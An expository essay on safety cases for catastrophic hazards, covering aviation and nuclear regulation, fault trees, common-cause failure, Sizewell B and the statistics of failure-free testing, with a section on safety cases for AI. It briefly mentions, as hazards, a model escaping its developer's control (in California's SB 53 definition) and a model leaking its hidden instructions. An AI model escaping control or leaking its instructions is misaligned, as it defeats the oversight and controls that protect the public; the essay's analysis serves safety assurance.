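# Safety Cases for Catastrophic Hazards: Initial Justification, Confidence and Revision

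## Safety cases and catastrophic hazards

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. British regulators have required safety cases from the operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and railways, and more recently from those who manage tall residential buildings. The operator has to present the argument to somebody else, usually a regulator, before the system starts to run. The requirements are strictest where the hazard is catastrophic, meaning that a failure could kill a great many people or cause irreparable damage.

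### Hazard, severity and risk

In safety engineering, a hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as a corroded pipe full of gas or a brake that has stopped responding. A hazard can persist for years without hurting anyone. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and probability is how likely it is to occur, per hour of operation, per year or per use. Risk combines the two. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes its version of these definitions from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards.

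A risk's severity and probability can be combined without multiplying them. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing one person and a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of killing a thousand both come to 0.001 expected deaths a year, yet few regulators would treat them alike. According to briefing slides from the National Defense Industrial Association, the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, gives each risk a code that pairs one severity category with one probability level, so rare disasters and frequent minor harms get different codes.

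Engineers try first to eliminate a hazard, and if they cannot, they lower its probability or severity. The risk that remains, and that somebody knowingly accepts, is the residual risk. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012, MIL-STD-882E) defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". This definition sets no level of risk and leaves the decision to the authority. With a catastrophic hazard, many of the people who would be harmed are neighbours or passengers who never agreed to the risk, which is one reason to make the authority's reasoning open to inspection.

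### The parts of a safety case

The UK Ministry of Defence asks that a safety case be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". A safety case has four parts. The claim is a statement of what is safe and how safe it is. The evidence is the test results, records and analyses. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. The scope is the system, use and conditions for which the claim holds.

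A thrust reverser makes a compact example. It is the device that turns an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing, and if it opens in mid-flight the aircraft may be lost. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives manufacturers two options. They can show that the aircraft would fly on and land safely after a reversal in flight, or they can assume that it would not and show that such a reversal is extremely improbable. A manufacturer who chose the second option might argue as follows (the numbers are invented):

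- Scope: this type of aircraft, under approved flying and maintenance procedures
  - Claim: the chance that the reverser opens in flight is about 1 in 10 billion per flight hour
    - Argument: two locks hold the reverser shut and either is enough, so both must fail; they fail independently, so the probabilities multiply
      - Evidence on lock A: inspection records, which put the chance of a hidden break at 1 in 10,000
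      - Evidence on lock B: bench tests, which put its failure rate at 1 in a million per hour
      - Evidence on independence: separate power supplies, separate wiring, different suppliers

The claim could be false even if the data on the locks are good, because it assumes that the locks fail independently. Suppose that one in every hundred failures of lock B has a cause that also breaks lock A, such as a mechanic fitting the same wrong bolt to both. The chance of losing both locks is then at least 1 in 100 million per hour, a hundred times higher than claimed. A list of test results would hide this weakness. The argument exposes it because a reviewer can identify the assumption of independence and ask what supports it.

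### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. The change was part of a move from rule-based to goal-based regulation. Under rule-based regulation, the regulator sets specific requirements, such as the thickness of a wall, the type of valve or a test every six months, and the operator shows that it has met them. Under goal-based regulation, the regulator sets the outcome, and the operator chooses how to achieve it and has to show that the system does so. According to Habli and colleagues, the reasoning is that the people who build and run a plant are best placed to decide how to achieve the outcome, and that written standards fall behind the technology in a fast-changing industry.

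The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in July 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every operator submit a safety case, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992. According to Habli and colleagues, Cullen's main reason concerned operators as much as inspectors, because writing the case would assure a company that it had understood its own risks. Railways took up the approach after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash of 1988, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in the safety policies for their AI models.

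Safety cases are widely used, but it is less certain that they work. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, concede that industries adopt them because the approach seems sound, and that critics have found no robust evidence of their effect as a form of regulation. They also describe how safety cases can become a paperwork exercise, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan found. The evidence is probably lacking partly because major accidents are too rare to compare regulatory regimes by counting them.

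Rule-based regulation is easier to enforce, because an inspector can check a wall with a ruler, whereas judging an argument takes expertise close to that of the person who wrote it. In practice, regulators mix the two styles. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance that accompanies the thrust-reverser rule, offers one acceptable way to comply and lets manufacturers propose others, which is goal-based in spirit. For emergency evacuation equipment, however, the agency dropped the probability goal. Evacuations vary so much that it could not define scenarios in which a manufacturer could demonstrate compliance, so it requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. Goal-based regulation works only if someone can demonstrate that the goal has been met, and for catastrophic hazards that is often in doubt.

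### What counts as catastrophic

Regulators sort harms into severity classes and allow less probability as severity rises. The FAA uses five classes for failures of aircraft systems.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
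| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

In US law a catastrophic failure condition is one that "would result in multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane". For safety assessments, "multiple" means two or more. Canada's aviation regulator asked the FAA to exclude deaths from the hazardous class, arguing that any death is catastrophic. The FAA declined because the change would have broken with industry practice and the European definition. The law also forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophic condition, and it requires each such condition to be "extremely improbable", meaning that it is not expected to occur during the whole working life of all aircraft of the type. The one-in-a-billion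 figure comes from the guidance and is not in the legal definition.

British regulators worked out that figure for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, so they allowed one systems-related catastrophe per 10 million hours. It proved impractical to check that total by adding up every possible failure, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of one per billion flight hours.

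The limit applies to each condition separately, and an aircraft has many. A type with 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours in all. Over that time, one condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.09 times on average, which fits the expectation that it won't happen. A hundred such conditions would together cause nine disasters on average. The FAA does not regard the figure as an accident-rate goal, and it does not accept the figure alone as proof if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It has kept the figure since Concorde because aircraft designed using fail-safe principles and engineering judgement alongside the arithmetic have remained acceptably safe in service.

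The Department of Defense's standard sets a lower threshold. Its top severity category, also called catastrophic, covers a mishap that could result in a single death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more.

California's threshold is far higher. The governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, describes it as the first US law on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The statute, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people,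 or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form.

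This definition differs in kind from the other two. It requires a single incident involving a listed form of conduct, so a model that gave slightly wrong medical advice to millions of people could kill far more than 50 without meeting it. The law also sets no probability. Large developers choose their own thresholds, publish a framework for managing the risk and must then comply with it, but the act does not require them to show that the remaining risk is below a given level.

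The threshold for calling a hazard "catastrophic" is one death in a weapons programme, two in an airliner and more than 50 casualties in California. One proposal for AI safety cases, which Feakins and colleagues cite, reserves the word for thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The hazards that are hardest to address in a safety case lie towards the upper end of this range: mass death, the loss of a whole system with everyone aboard, or irreversible damage on a large scale.

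### As low as reasonably practicable

British law can require more of an operator than meeting a target, because risk must be reduced until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This test deliberately favours safety, but there is no agreed figure for how disproportionate the cost must be.

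Suppose that 200 people work on a platform and that the chance of a fire that kills them all is 1 in 10,000 a year. A new shut-off system would halve that chance for the platform's remaining 25 years, saving an expected 200 × 0.00005 × 25 = 0.25 lives. If the assessors value a life at £2 million, the benefit is £500,000. An operator would find it hard to justify refusing a system that cost £1 million. At £50 million, a hundred times the benefit, refusal would be easy to defend. But this judgement depends on the estimated probability of the fire. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000 a year, the benefit would be £5 million, the £50 million system would cost only ten times the benefit, and refusal would be open to argument.

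If an AI model had even a negligible chance of ending humanity, the severity would seem to be infinite, and no finite probability could make the risk acceptable. Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP eases this problem, because it lets an operator go ahead once further risk reduction would be grossly disproportionate. It is hard to see how, since no cost of reducing the probability of an infinite harm is ever disproportionate. Regulators who face an extreme harm have to rely on something else, such as the British doctrine that some risks are too great to accept whatever the benefit, and that again requires a believable estimate of the probability.

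### Why such hazards are hard to assure

Catastrophic events are so rare that there are few credible estimates of their probability. Aviation has the advantage of enough flying to reveal mistakes in its safety rules. From 1970 until 2024, the general US safety rules for aircraft systems did not prevent certification of an aircraft in which a hidden fault and one further failure could together cause a catastrophe. The FAA tightened the rules after accidents, incidents and service difficulties, and now limits the probability of the hidden fault in any such pair to 1 in 1,000. An industry with only a few plants, or a technology only a few years old, has no comparable operating record.

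Engineers can break a lock on a bench to test it, but they cannot set fire to a crewed platform or release a weapon on a city to see whether the safeguards hold. Instead, they test the components and use those results to argue that the whole system is safe. Even for aircraft, no test programme could fly the billions of hours needed to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour.

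Catastrophic harm also cannot be undone. After a crash, investigators can find the cause and the regulator can ground other aircraft of the type, which protects later passengers but not those already harmed. Safety cases spread through British industry in the same way, in response to successive disasters. This approach fails where even one disaster is more than a society can accept, because the argument made before operation must then provide the assurance that elsewhere comes from experience. How should engineers build such an argument, from the hazard down to the evidence, so that an outsider can find its weakest step? How far can anyone trust it on the day the system starts? And what can later revision add once the system is running, if the most informative event is the one that must never happen?

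## How the argument is built, from hazard to evidence

A safety case starts from what could go wrong and ends with a file of test reports, analyses and inspection records. The steps between are deciding what to claim, breaking the claim into parts small enough to check, and justifying each breakdown. A nuclear reactor's shutdown system is a convenient example because it has one job and everybody agrees on what failure means.

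The system monitors the reactor and stops the chain reaction when something goes wrong. Suppose that it has two channels, each with its own sensors, logic and means of stopping the reaction. Channel A drops control rods into the core, and channel B injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons. Either is enough. An occasion on which the reactor needs to shut down is a demand, and the chance that a channel does not respond to one is its probability of failure on demand. (The figures for this reactor are invented.)

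### Finding the hazards

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method chemical engineers developed in the 1960s, a team works through the plant drawings section by section. The team combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and temperature. For "no flow" in the main coolant pipe, the team asks what could cause it (a stopped pump, a closed valve, a broken pipe), what would follow, and what would protect the plant.

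A fault tree runs from the harm back to its causes. The analyst writes "reactor does not shut down" at the top and puts an AND gate below it, because both shutdown channels must fail. Each channel has an OR gate below it, because a channel fails if its sensors, its logic or its mechanism fails. The analyst then combines the probabilities of these failures. Small probabilities roughly add at an OR gate, and probabilities multiply at an AND gate if the failures are independent. In a safety report on the EPR, a reactor design for Britain, EDF Energy used fault trees to estimate how likely each system was to fail, then used event trees, which run forward from an initiating fault, to estimate how often the core would be damaged.

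Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. For every command, the analyst asks what would happen if it never came, came when it shouldn't, came too early or too late, or stopped too soon. For example, if a technician blocks channel B for a test and nobody unblocks it, no component has broken, so an analyst who was listing broken parts could easily miss the hazard.

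In *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft of guidance for its inspectors, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects operators to identify "all initiating faults" that could give anyone a significant dose of radiation. The search should be systematic and auditable, and cover every operating state, human error, and hazards from inside and outside the plant.

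### The top claim and its scope

Suppose the search shows about one demand a year, and that a failure to shut down could release radioactivity over a wide area. The top claim is then that the chance of the reactor failing to shut down when needed is no more than 1 in 10 million a year. For accidents that would kill 100 or more people, the ONR draft has two levels. Above 1 in 100,000 a year, ONR regards the risk as unacceptable, and below 1 in 10 million, its inspectors should not press for further improvement. Both levels cover a whole site, so this failure alone could reach the lower one.

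The claim needs a scope, which here might be this reactor, with this fuel, at power, with each channel tested monthly and no more than one out for maintenance at a time. Refuelling falls outside that scope and needs its own argument. The demand rate matters as much as the hardware, because the same two channels would be ten times as dangerous with ten demands a year instead of one.

### Splitting the claim

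With one demand a year, the top claim requires that the system fail on no more than 1 in 10 million demands. Nobody can test that directly, since it would take tens of millions of realistic demands. The safety case therefore splits the claim by pathway to harm. The reactor stays on only if both channels fail on the same demand. If channel A fails on 1 demand in 1,000, channel B fails on 1 in 10,000, and the two fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same demand is 0.001 × 0.0001, or 1 in 10 million.

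Every such split needs a warrant, meaning a reason to believe that the parts add up to the whole. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) call a step deductive if the truth of the parts guarantees the truth of the parent claim, and inductive if the parts only support it. They want steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Splitting a claim over a list of hazards, components or pathways is deductive only with a further claim that the list is complete, which needs its own evidence. Where an author can't yet support that further claim, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a placeholder, "something missing here", that stays visible until somebody fills it.

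The shutdown argument has at least three side claims: the reactor can stay on only if both channels fail, each channel can detect every kind of demand, and no single cause can disable both channels.

An author can also split faults too finely. The ONR draft lets operators leave faults rarer than about 1 in 100,000 a year out of the detailed analysis of what the plant is designed to withstand. A pipe break with a frequency of 1 in 50,000 a year must be included, but if an operator split it into breaks at five points along the pipe, each with a frequency of 1 in 250,000 a year, all five could be left out. ONR tells operators not to subdivide similar faults to evade its requirements.

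### Attaching evidence and recording defeaters

In early design a safety case is mostly a statement of intent, and evidence is added as design and construction proceed. For channel A the best evidence is a long run of tests on randomly chosen demands that match real ones. The tests are only as good as the oracle, the means of deciding whether each response was correct. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an oracle that engineers had checked thoroughly against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, the old checks provide no evidence about the parts that changed. Bloomfield and Rushby want safety case authors to ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false.

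The evidence that the channels are independent is the same kind used for the thrust reverser's two locks: separate wiring, separate power and different suppliers. Each item rules out only one way for the channels to fail together.

A defeater is a specific reason a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might be wrong. It can undercut the evidence, as when a reviewer notices that the test rig simulated the sensors, so nobody tested the real ones. Or it can rebut the claim, as when both channels of the same design missed a demand at another plant. Bloomfield and Rushby compare defeaters to hazards and want safety case authors to search for them just as systematically and keep a record. For each defeater, those authors then have to show that the objection fails, change the system or the argument, or state openly that they accept the remaining doubt.

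### One fragment in two notations

Engineers usually draw these arguments as diagrams in one of two notations. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s, and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) dates from the same period. The shutdown argument is laid out below.

| Text in the diagram | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| The system fails on no more than 1 in 10 million demands | Goal | Claim |
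| This reactor, at power, with monthly tests | Context | Wording of the claim |
| Both channels must fail, so multiply their probabilities | Strategy | Argument |
| No single cause disables both channels | Assumption, or a further goal | Side claim |
| Channel A fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands | Sub-goal | Subclaim |
| Channel B fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands | Sub-goal | Subclaim |
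| Test records, design reviews, cable drawings | Solutions | Evidence |

GSN and CAE are nearly interchangeable except in the fourth row. GSN has a symbol for an assumption, which an author may leave unsupported. In the version of CAE that Bloomfield and Rushby use, a side claim needs support like any other claim, and leaving it unsupported is a fault in the argument. An author who enters independence as a GSN assumption follows the rules of the notation but leaves the most doubtful statement in the diagram without evidence.

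Neither notation guarantees a good argument. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the Nimrod loss, criticised consultants for producing GSN charts that were yards long. He also warned that a chart whose top goal is "the aircraft is acceptably safe" encourages its authors to work towards a conclusion they have already reached.

### When one cause disables both channels

Suppose some shared cause disables both channels on 1 demand in 100,000, as one wrong bolt could break both of the thrust reverser's locks. The cause might be a flood, a wrong calibration procedure or an error in the document both design teams worked from. The chance of losing the system is then 0.00001 + 0.99999 × 0.0000001, or about 1 in 99,000.

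| Case | Chance that the system fails on a demand | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Channels fail independently | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| Shared cause at 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 99,000 | 101 |
| Same shared cause, channel A ten times better | About 1 in 99,900 | 100 |
| Shared cause at 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | 1,001 |

The shared cause accounts for 99% of the risk, so improving channel A would barely reduce it. Adding a third channel open to the same cause would help no more. The figure of 1 in 100,000 is not pessimistic, since it requires only that one in ten of channel B's failures has a cause that also defeats channel A.

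ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) advises that claims about common cause failure should generally be no better than one failure per 100,000 demands. The regulator judged this to be the best figure that the data and methods then available could support for a simple system, and it suggests 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000 for complex or novel ones. An operator with exceptionally good data may argue for a lower failure rate. The corresponding clause of the 2026 draft gives no number but keeps the reasoning that the possibility of a common cause limits reliability, however many duplicate parts the designer adds. By the reasoning in either edition, nobody should have accepted the original claim of 1 in 10 million from two channels.

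Independence is the weakest claim in the argument, partly because testing each channel separately provides no evidence for it. Tests can confirm that channel A fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and channel B on 1 in 10,000, even if both fail on the same demands. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) cites a series of careful experiments showing that separately developed programs do not fail independently. This happens because some demands are harder than others.

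Suppose that 1 demand in 100 is hard, that neither channel ever fails on an easy one, and that on a hard one channel A fails 10% of the time and channel B 1% of the time. Channel A then fails on 1 demand in 1,000 overall and channel B on 1 in 10,000, as the tests showed. But both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 of all demands, which is 1 in 100,000. The system therefore fails 100 times as often as the product of the two failure rates would predict, even though the channels share no parts, designers or power supply. Littlewood and Rushby give the probability that both channels fail as the product of their failure probabilities plus a covariance. The covariance measures how far the same demands are difficult for both channels, and few assessors would know its value.

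Shared misunderstandings are just as hard to see. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 lost power in two of its four engines over Europe, and the crew found the tanks for those engines empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever one was judged healthier, but that computer had lost the ability to send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level and raised a warning, but the warning computer ignored it because it was programmed to accept that device's warnings only if both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby attribute the loss of both the fuel control and the alarm to one mistaken idea about what made a computer healthy.

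Designers respond by making the channels as different as they can, with different physical principles, manufacturers and design teams, and by keeping them apart so that one fire can't reach both. They also avoid relying on any single system. Defence in depth, as the ONR draft sets it out, has five levels:

1. sound design that prevents faults;
2. controls and alarms that catch abnormal operation early;
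3. safety systems that stop a fault from becoming an accident (the shutdown system belongs here);
4. measures that limit a severe accident;
5. emergency response on and off the site.

If a containment building contained the radioactivity nine times out of ten when shutdown failed, the chance of a large release would fall tenfold. But that calculation assumes that whatever disabled the shutdown system did not also damage the building, so it again relies on the failures being independent. ONR warns that the most severe hazards can threaten more than one level of defence at once.

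### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby propose a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that two complicated channels fail independently. Channel A is complex and imperfect, with a measured probability of failure. Channel B must be so simple that it might have no design fault. They call such a channel "possibly perfect", where "perfect" means that it would never fail in a way that matters for safety, however many demands it met. Assessors then multiply channel A's probability of failure by the probability that channel B is imperfect, rather than by the probability that channel B fails on a given demand.

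A perfect channel B handles every demand, however hard, so the system fails on a given demand only if channel A fails on it and channel B is imperfect. To be cautious, they assume that an imperfect channel B fails whenever channel A does. Whether channel B is imperfect is fixed by its design and is the same for every demand, so a failure of channel A on a hard demand does not make channel B more likely to be imperfect. The chance that the system fails is therefore no greater than the chance that channel A fails multiplied by the chance that channel B is imperfect.

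One kind of dependence remains, in the minds of the assessors. If channel A fails in a test because its designers misread the requirements, an assessor will start to doubt channel B as well. Littlewood and Rushby collect all such shared doubts in one term, C, the probability that something common to both channels is wrong, and assume that the system then always fails:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B imperfect)

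For a well-designed system they suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for channel A and 1 in 100 for the chance that channel B is imperfect, which gives a bound of about 2 in 100,000.

The method requires that channel B be simple enough for a claim of perfection to be believable and that the two channels share almost nothing. Perfection means meeting the real safety requirements, so a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification is good evidence but not enough, because the specification may be wrong. If testing or analysis during the final assessment reveals a single fault in channel B, the claim fails and the developers must replace the whole channel. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, adds that perfection is possible for sufficiently simple software but never certain, and explores a weaker notion, "quasi-perfection", to address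 some shortcomings of the original.

A 1 in 10,000 chance that channel B is imperfect is also a much stronger claim than a 1 in 10,000 chance that it fails on a demand, because a channel can fail that rarely and still be certain to contain a fault. For the invented reactor, Littlewood and Rushby's example figures give a risk 200 times the target. Even with 1 in 10,000 for imperfection, the result is about 1 in 99,000, as before, because C dominates. They think C could plausibly be as low as 1 in 10 million, but they prefer 1 in 100,000 because C also has to cover the assessors' linked doubts. They acknowledge that this limits what anyone can claim, and they leave open whether the limit is realistic or their method is too crude. The method does give a sound reason to multiply two of the numbers, which the simple argument lacked.

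### What Sizewell B claimed

Littlewood and Rushby's idea came out of Littlewood's work in the early 1990s on the safety assessment of Sizewell B, an English pressurised water reactor. The reactor has two protection systems, and either can shut it down. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was a probability of failure on demand no worse than 1 in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and does not depend on software. Littlewood and Rushby write only that somebody might have been able to claim that the secondary system was free of design faults, and they present their calculation, which uses a probability of perfection, as new.

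The reactor also differed from the simple two-channel model because its secondary system did not cover every fault. According to Hansard (1989), the record of proceedings in the British Parliament, the minister Michael Spicer told MPs that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary system against "the less unlikely faults". The plant therefore had only one channel against the rarest faults, so the argument for those faults has to rest on their rarity. If a fault is expected to occur once in 10,000 years and the only channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000, the combined frequency is 1 in 10 million a year. This result is as good as the earlier one, but it depends on an estimate of the fault's frequency instead of on a second channel, and engineers have the least data on rare faults.

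According to a minister's later answer in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the operation of the primary system's software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case. Part of the evidence was static analysis, in which engineers examine code without running it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) covers that work. It also cites two of the operator's engineers who worked on an easily overlooked step in the argument, showing that the program stored in the chips matched the source code.

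### Can anyone list every hazard?

Everything so far depends on the initial list of hazards. If the HAZOP team missed a way for the reactor to overheat, the argument contains no claim, evidence or number for it, but the diagram still looks complete.

Some splits are complete by logic, since a reactor is either at power or not. Others are complete by physics, because the fuel overheats only if it produces too much heat or loses too much of its cooling. A shutdown system can also respond to symptoms whatever their cause. If it trips on high temperature, high pressure or excess neutrons, it will catch many faults that nobody listed. Under ONR's draft, the most important safety systems should detect faults in diverse ways, preferably through different variables, which gives some protection against an incomplete list.

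It does not protect against a hazard that also disables the sensors, or one that releases radioactivity without passing through the reactor core. Operators also deliberately leave out some known hazards, because ONR's 2014 principles let them exclude those with a frequency demonstrably below once in ten million years. Each exclusion is reasonable, but a hundred hazards just below the line would have a combined frequency of about 1 in 100,000 a year, which is presumably why the same principle requires operators to retain any that could contribute significantly to the overall risk. The principle does not cover hazards that nobody thought of.

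The evidence that the list is complete therefore concerns how many methods the team used, who took part in the search, and whether a second team found anything new. This support is inductive and can weaken with time. When ONR (2025) assessed the third periodic safety review of Sizewell B, after about thirty years of operation, it considered the review adequate in 12 of 15 assessments. But it found that the operator had not reviewed the safety cases for hazards to the extent that good practice required. ONR did not report a missing hazard in this finding. Still, the operator fell short on this point after three decades of running a single reactor of a familiar type.

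### Dropping the full list for AI

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), based mainly at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the full list is infeasible for AI systems. Engineers build a reactor to a specification, whereas developers train a large AI model on vast amounts of data with a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and find out afterwards what it can do. The model's behaviour also changes with the instructions, tools and data that users give it, and an outside supplier may update it without notice. New capabilities and risks therefore come to light only in testing that resembles real use, or later.

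The proposed alternative is "discovery-driven evaluation". The top claim has the form "AI system X is safe for interaction tasks in context C under control K". Three arguments support it. The first is deductive and covers controls such as limits on access, isolation from other systems and caps on the rate of use. The second is causal. When testers discover a risk, such as the model leaking its hidden instructions, the developers explain the mechanism and fix it. The third is statistical and shows that the measured rate of the problem after the fix is below a threshold, within a stated margin of error. The search for new risks continues, and its results are added to the case and inform the triggers for monitoring.

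This is a good description of how developers learn about their models, and it is more candid than presenting an incomplete list as complete. But it gives up the side claim that made the argument deductive. The causal and statistical arguments cover only the risks that testers have found. In the shutdown example, this would be like adding up the known pathways and leaving an unknown term beside the total. If that term were 1 in 100,000 a year, it would far exceed a target of 1 in 10 million, just as the common cause did, and no amount of work on the known pathways would reduce it. Bloomfield and Rushby meant their "something missing here" as a temporary marker for the early stages of a project, but a discovery-driven case would have to keep it permanently.

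The approach also relies on discovering each hazard without a catastrophe. That works for prompt leaks, which testers can provoke repeatedly, but not if the first sign of a hazard is the catastrophe or if testers can't safely provoke the behaviour at all. Lee and colleagues note that inference from test results depends on how well the tests cover real conditions and can't guarantee future behaviour. Their one case study doesn't try out the approach. It concerns an AI model that helps score government tenders, where no lives were at stake, and it compares the model with human reviewers. Across 200 synthetic tenders, a human and the AI gave inconsistent results 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans.

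An incomplete list of dangers weakens the argument from controls least, because that argument does not need such a list. Isolation restrains a model whatever it turns out to be capable of, much as a temperature trip stops a reactor whatever caused the heat. The paper gives the example of a system with no external network access, which cannot leak sensitive data. That conclusion follows deductively only if the network is the sole way out. A user could copy the data to a drive, or an administrator could open a connection for maintenance and forget to close it. Such a case still needs a complete list of exits, but there are fewer exits than dangers, and engineers can inspect them before the system runs. Where a danger might first be discovered through a catastrophe, the safety case has to rely mostly on controls.

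## What testing before deployment can show

The most direct way to support a claimed failure rate is to run the system in realistic conditions, before anyone depends on it, and count the failures. One failure in a few hundred runs is enough to reject a claim that the rate is very low. Supporting such a claim takes far more testing, and a short calculation gives the amount.

### The failure-free testing rule

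Suppose that assessors want to claim that a system fails on no more than a fraction p of demands. If the true fraction were exactly p, the system would pass one test with probability 1 − p and pass n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability shrinks as n grows. Once it has dropped to some small value a, the assessors can argue that a system as bad as p would probably have failed by now, and they claim p with confidence 1 − a. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = a gives n = ln(a)/ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

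n ≈ ln(1/a) / p

The value of ln(1/a) is about 4.6 for 99% confidence and about 3 for 95%. The same rule applies to hours or miles if the chance of failure per hour or mile stays constant.

| Claim | Confidence | Testing needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 99% | 4,600 demands |
| At most 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 99% | 46,000 demands |
| At most 1 failure in 10 million demands | 99% | 46 million demands |
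| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 95% | 275 million miles |
| At most 1 failure per billion hours | 99% | 4.6 billion hours |

Statistical confidence of 99% means that at most one in a hundred systems with a failure probability of p or more would pass the test. It does not mean that assessors should be 99% sure of the claim, because that also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test.

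The tests in the first two rows are feasible. Littlewood (2000) reports in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers ran a test on the scale of the second row for the software of Sizewell B's primary protection system, though only after the plant had its licence. The last row, the aviation figure for a single catastrophic failure condition, would require about 525,000 years of testing, or 525 years with a thousand copies running day and night.

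The row on road deaths comes from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, published by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The paper used the 2013 death rate for human drivers in the United States to calculate how far driverless cars would have to go without killing anyone to show that they were at least as safe. The answer was 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour. A car twice as safe as a human driver would have a 78% chance of being involved in a death, and so failing the test, before it had gone that far.

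A test that allows for some deaths has to be longer. To show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. For a car that is 5% safer, the distance is 215 billion miles. By contrast, 1.6 million miles without a crash, about a month's driving, would show that the cars have reported crashes no more often than human drivers do. Test-driving can therefore measure the rates of dents and minor injuries long before it can measure the rate of deaths.

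### What the assessors believed beforehand

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, treated the problem in Bayesian terms, so that assessors begin with a belief about the failure rate and update it on the test results. Suppose that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, and that the assessors know so little that they treat every value of λ as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, high rates look unlikely, and the weight on each rate is proportional to e^(−λt). The chance of surviving a further s hours is e^(−λs), averaged over those weights, which works out as

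P(no failure in the next s hours) = t / (t + s)

A system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of lasting that long again. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has about 1 chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. To show an even chance of lasting another billion hours, the assessors would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing.

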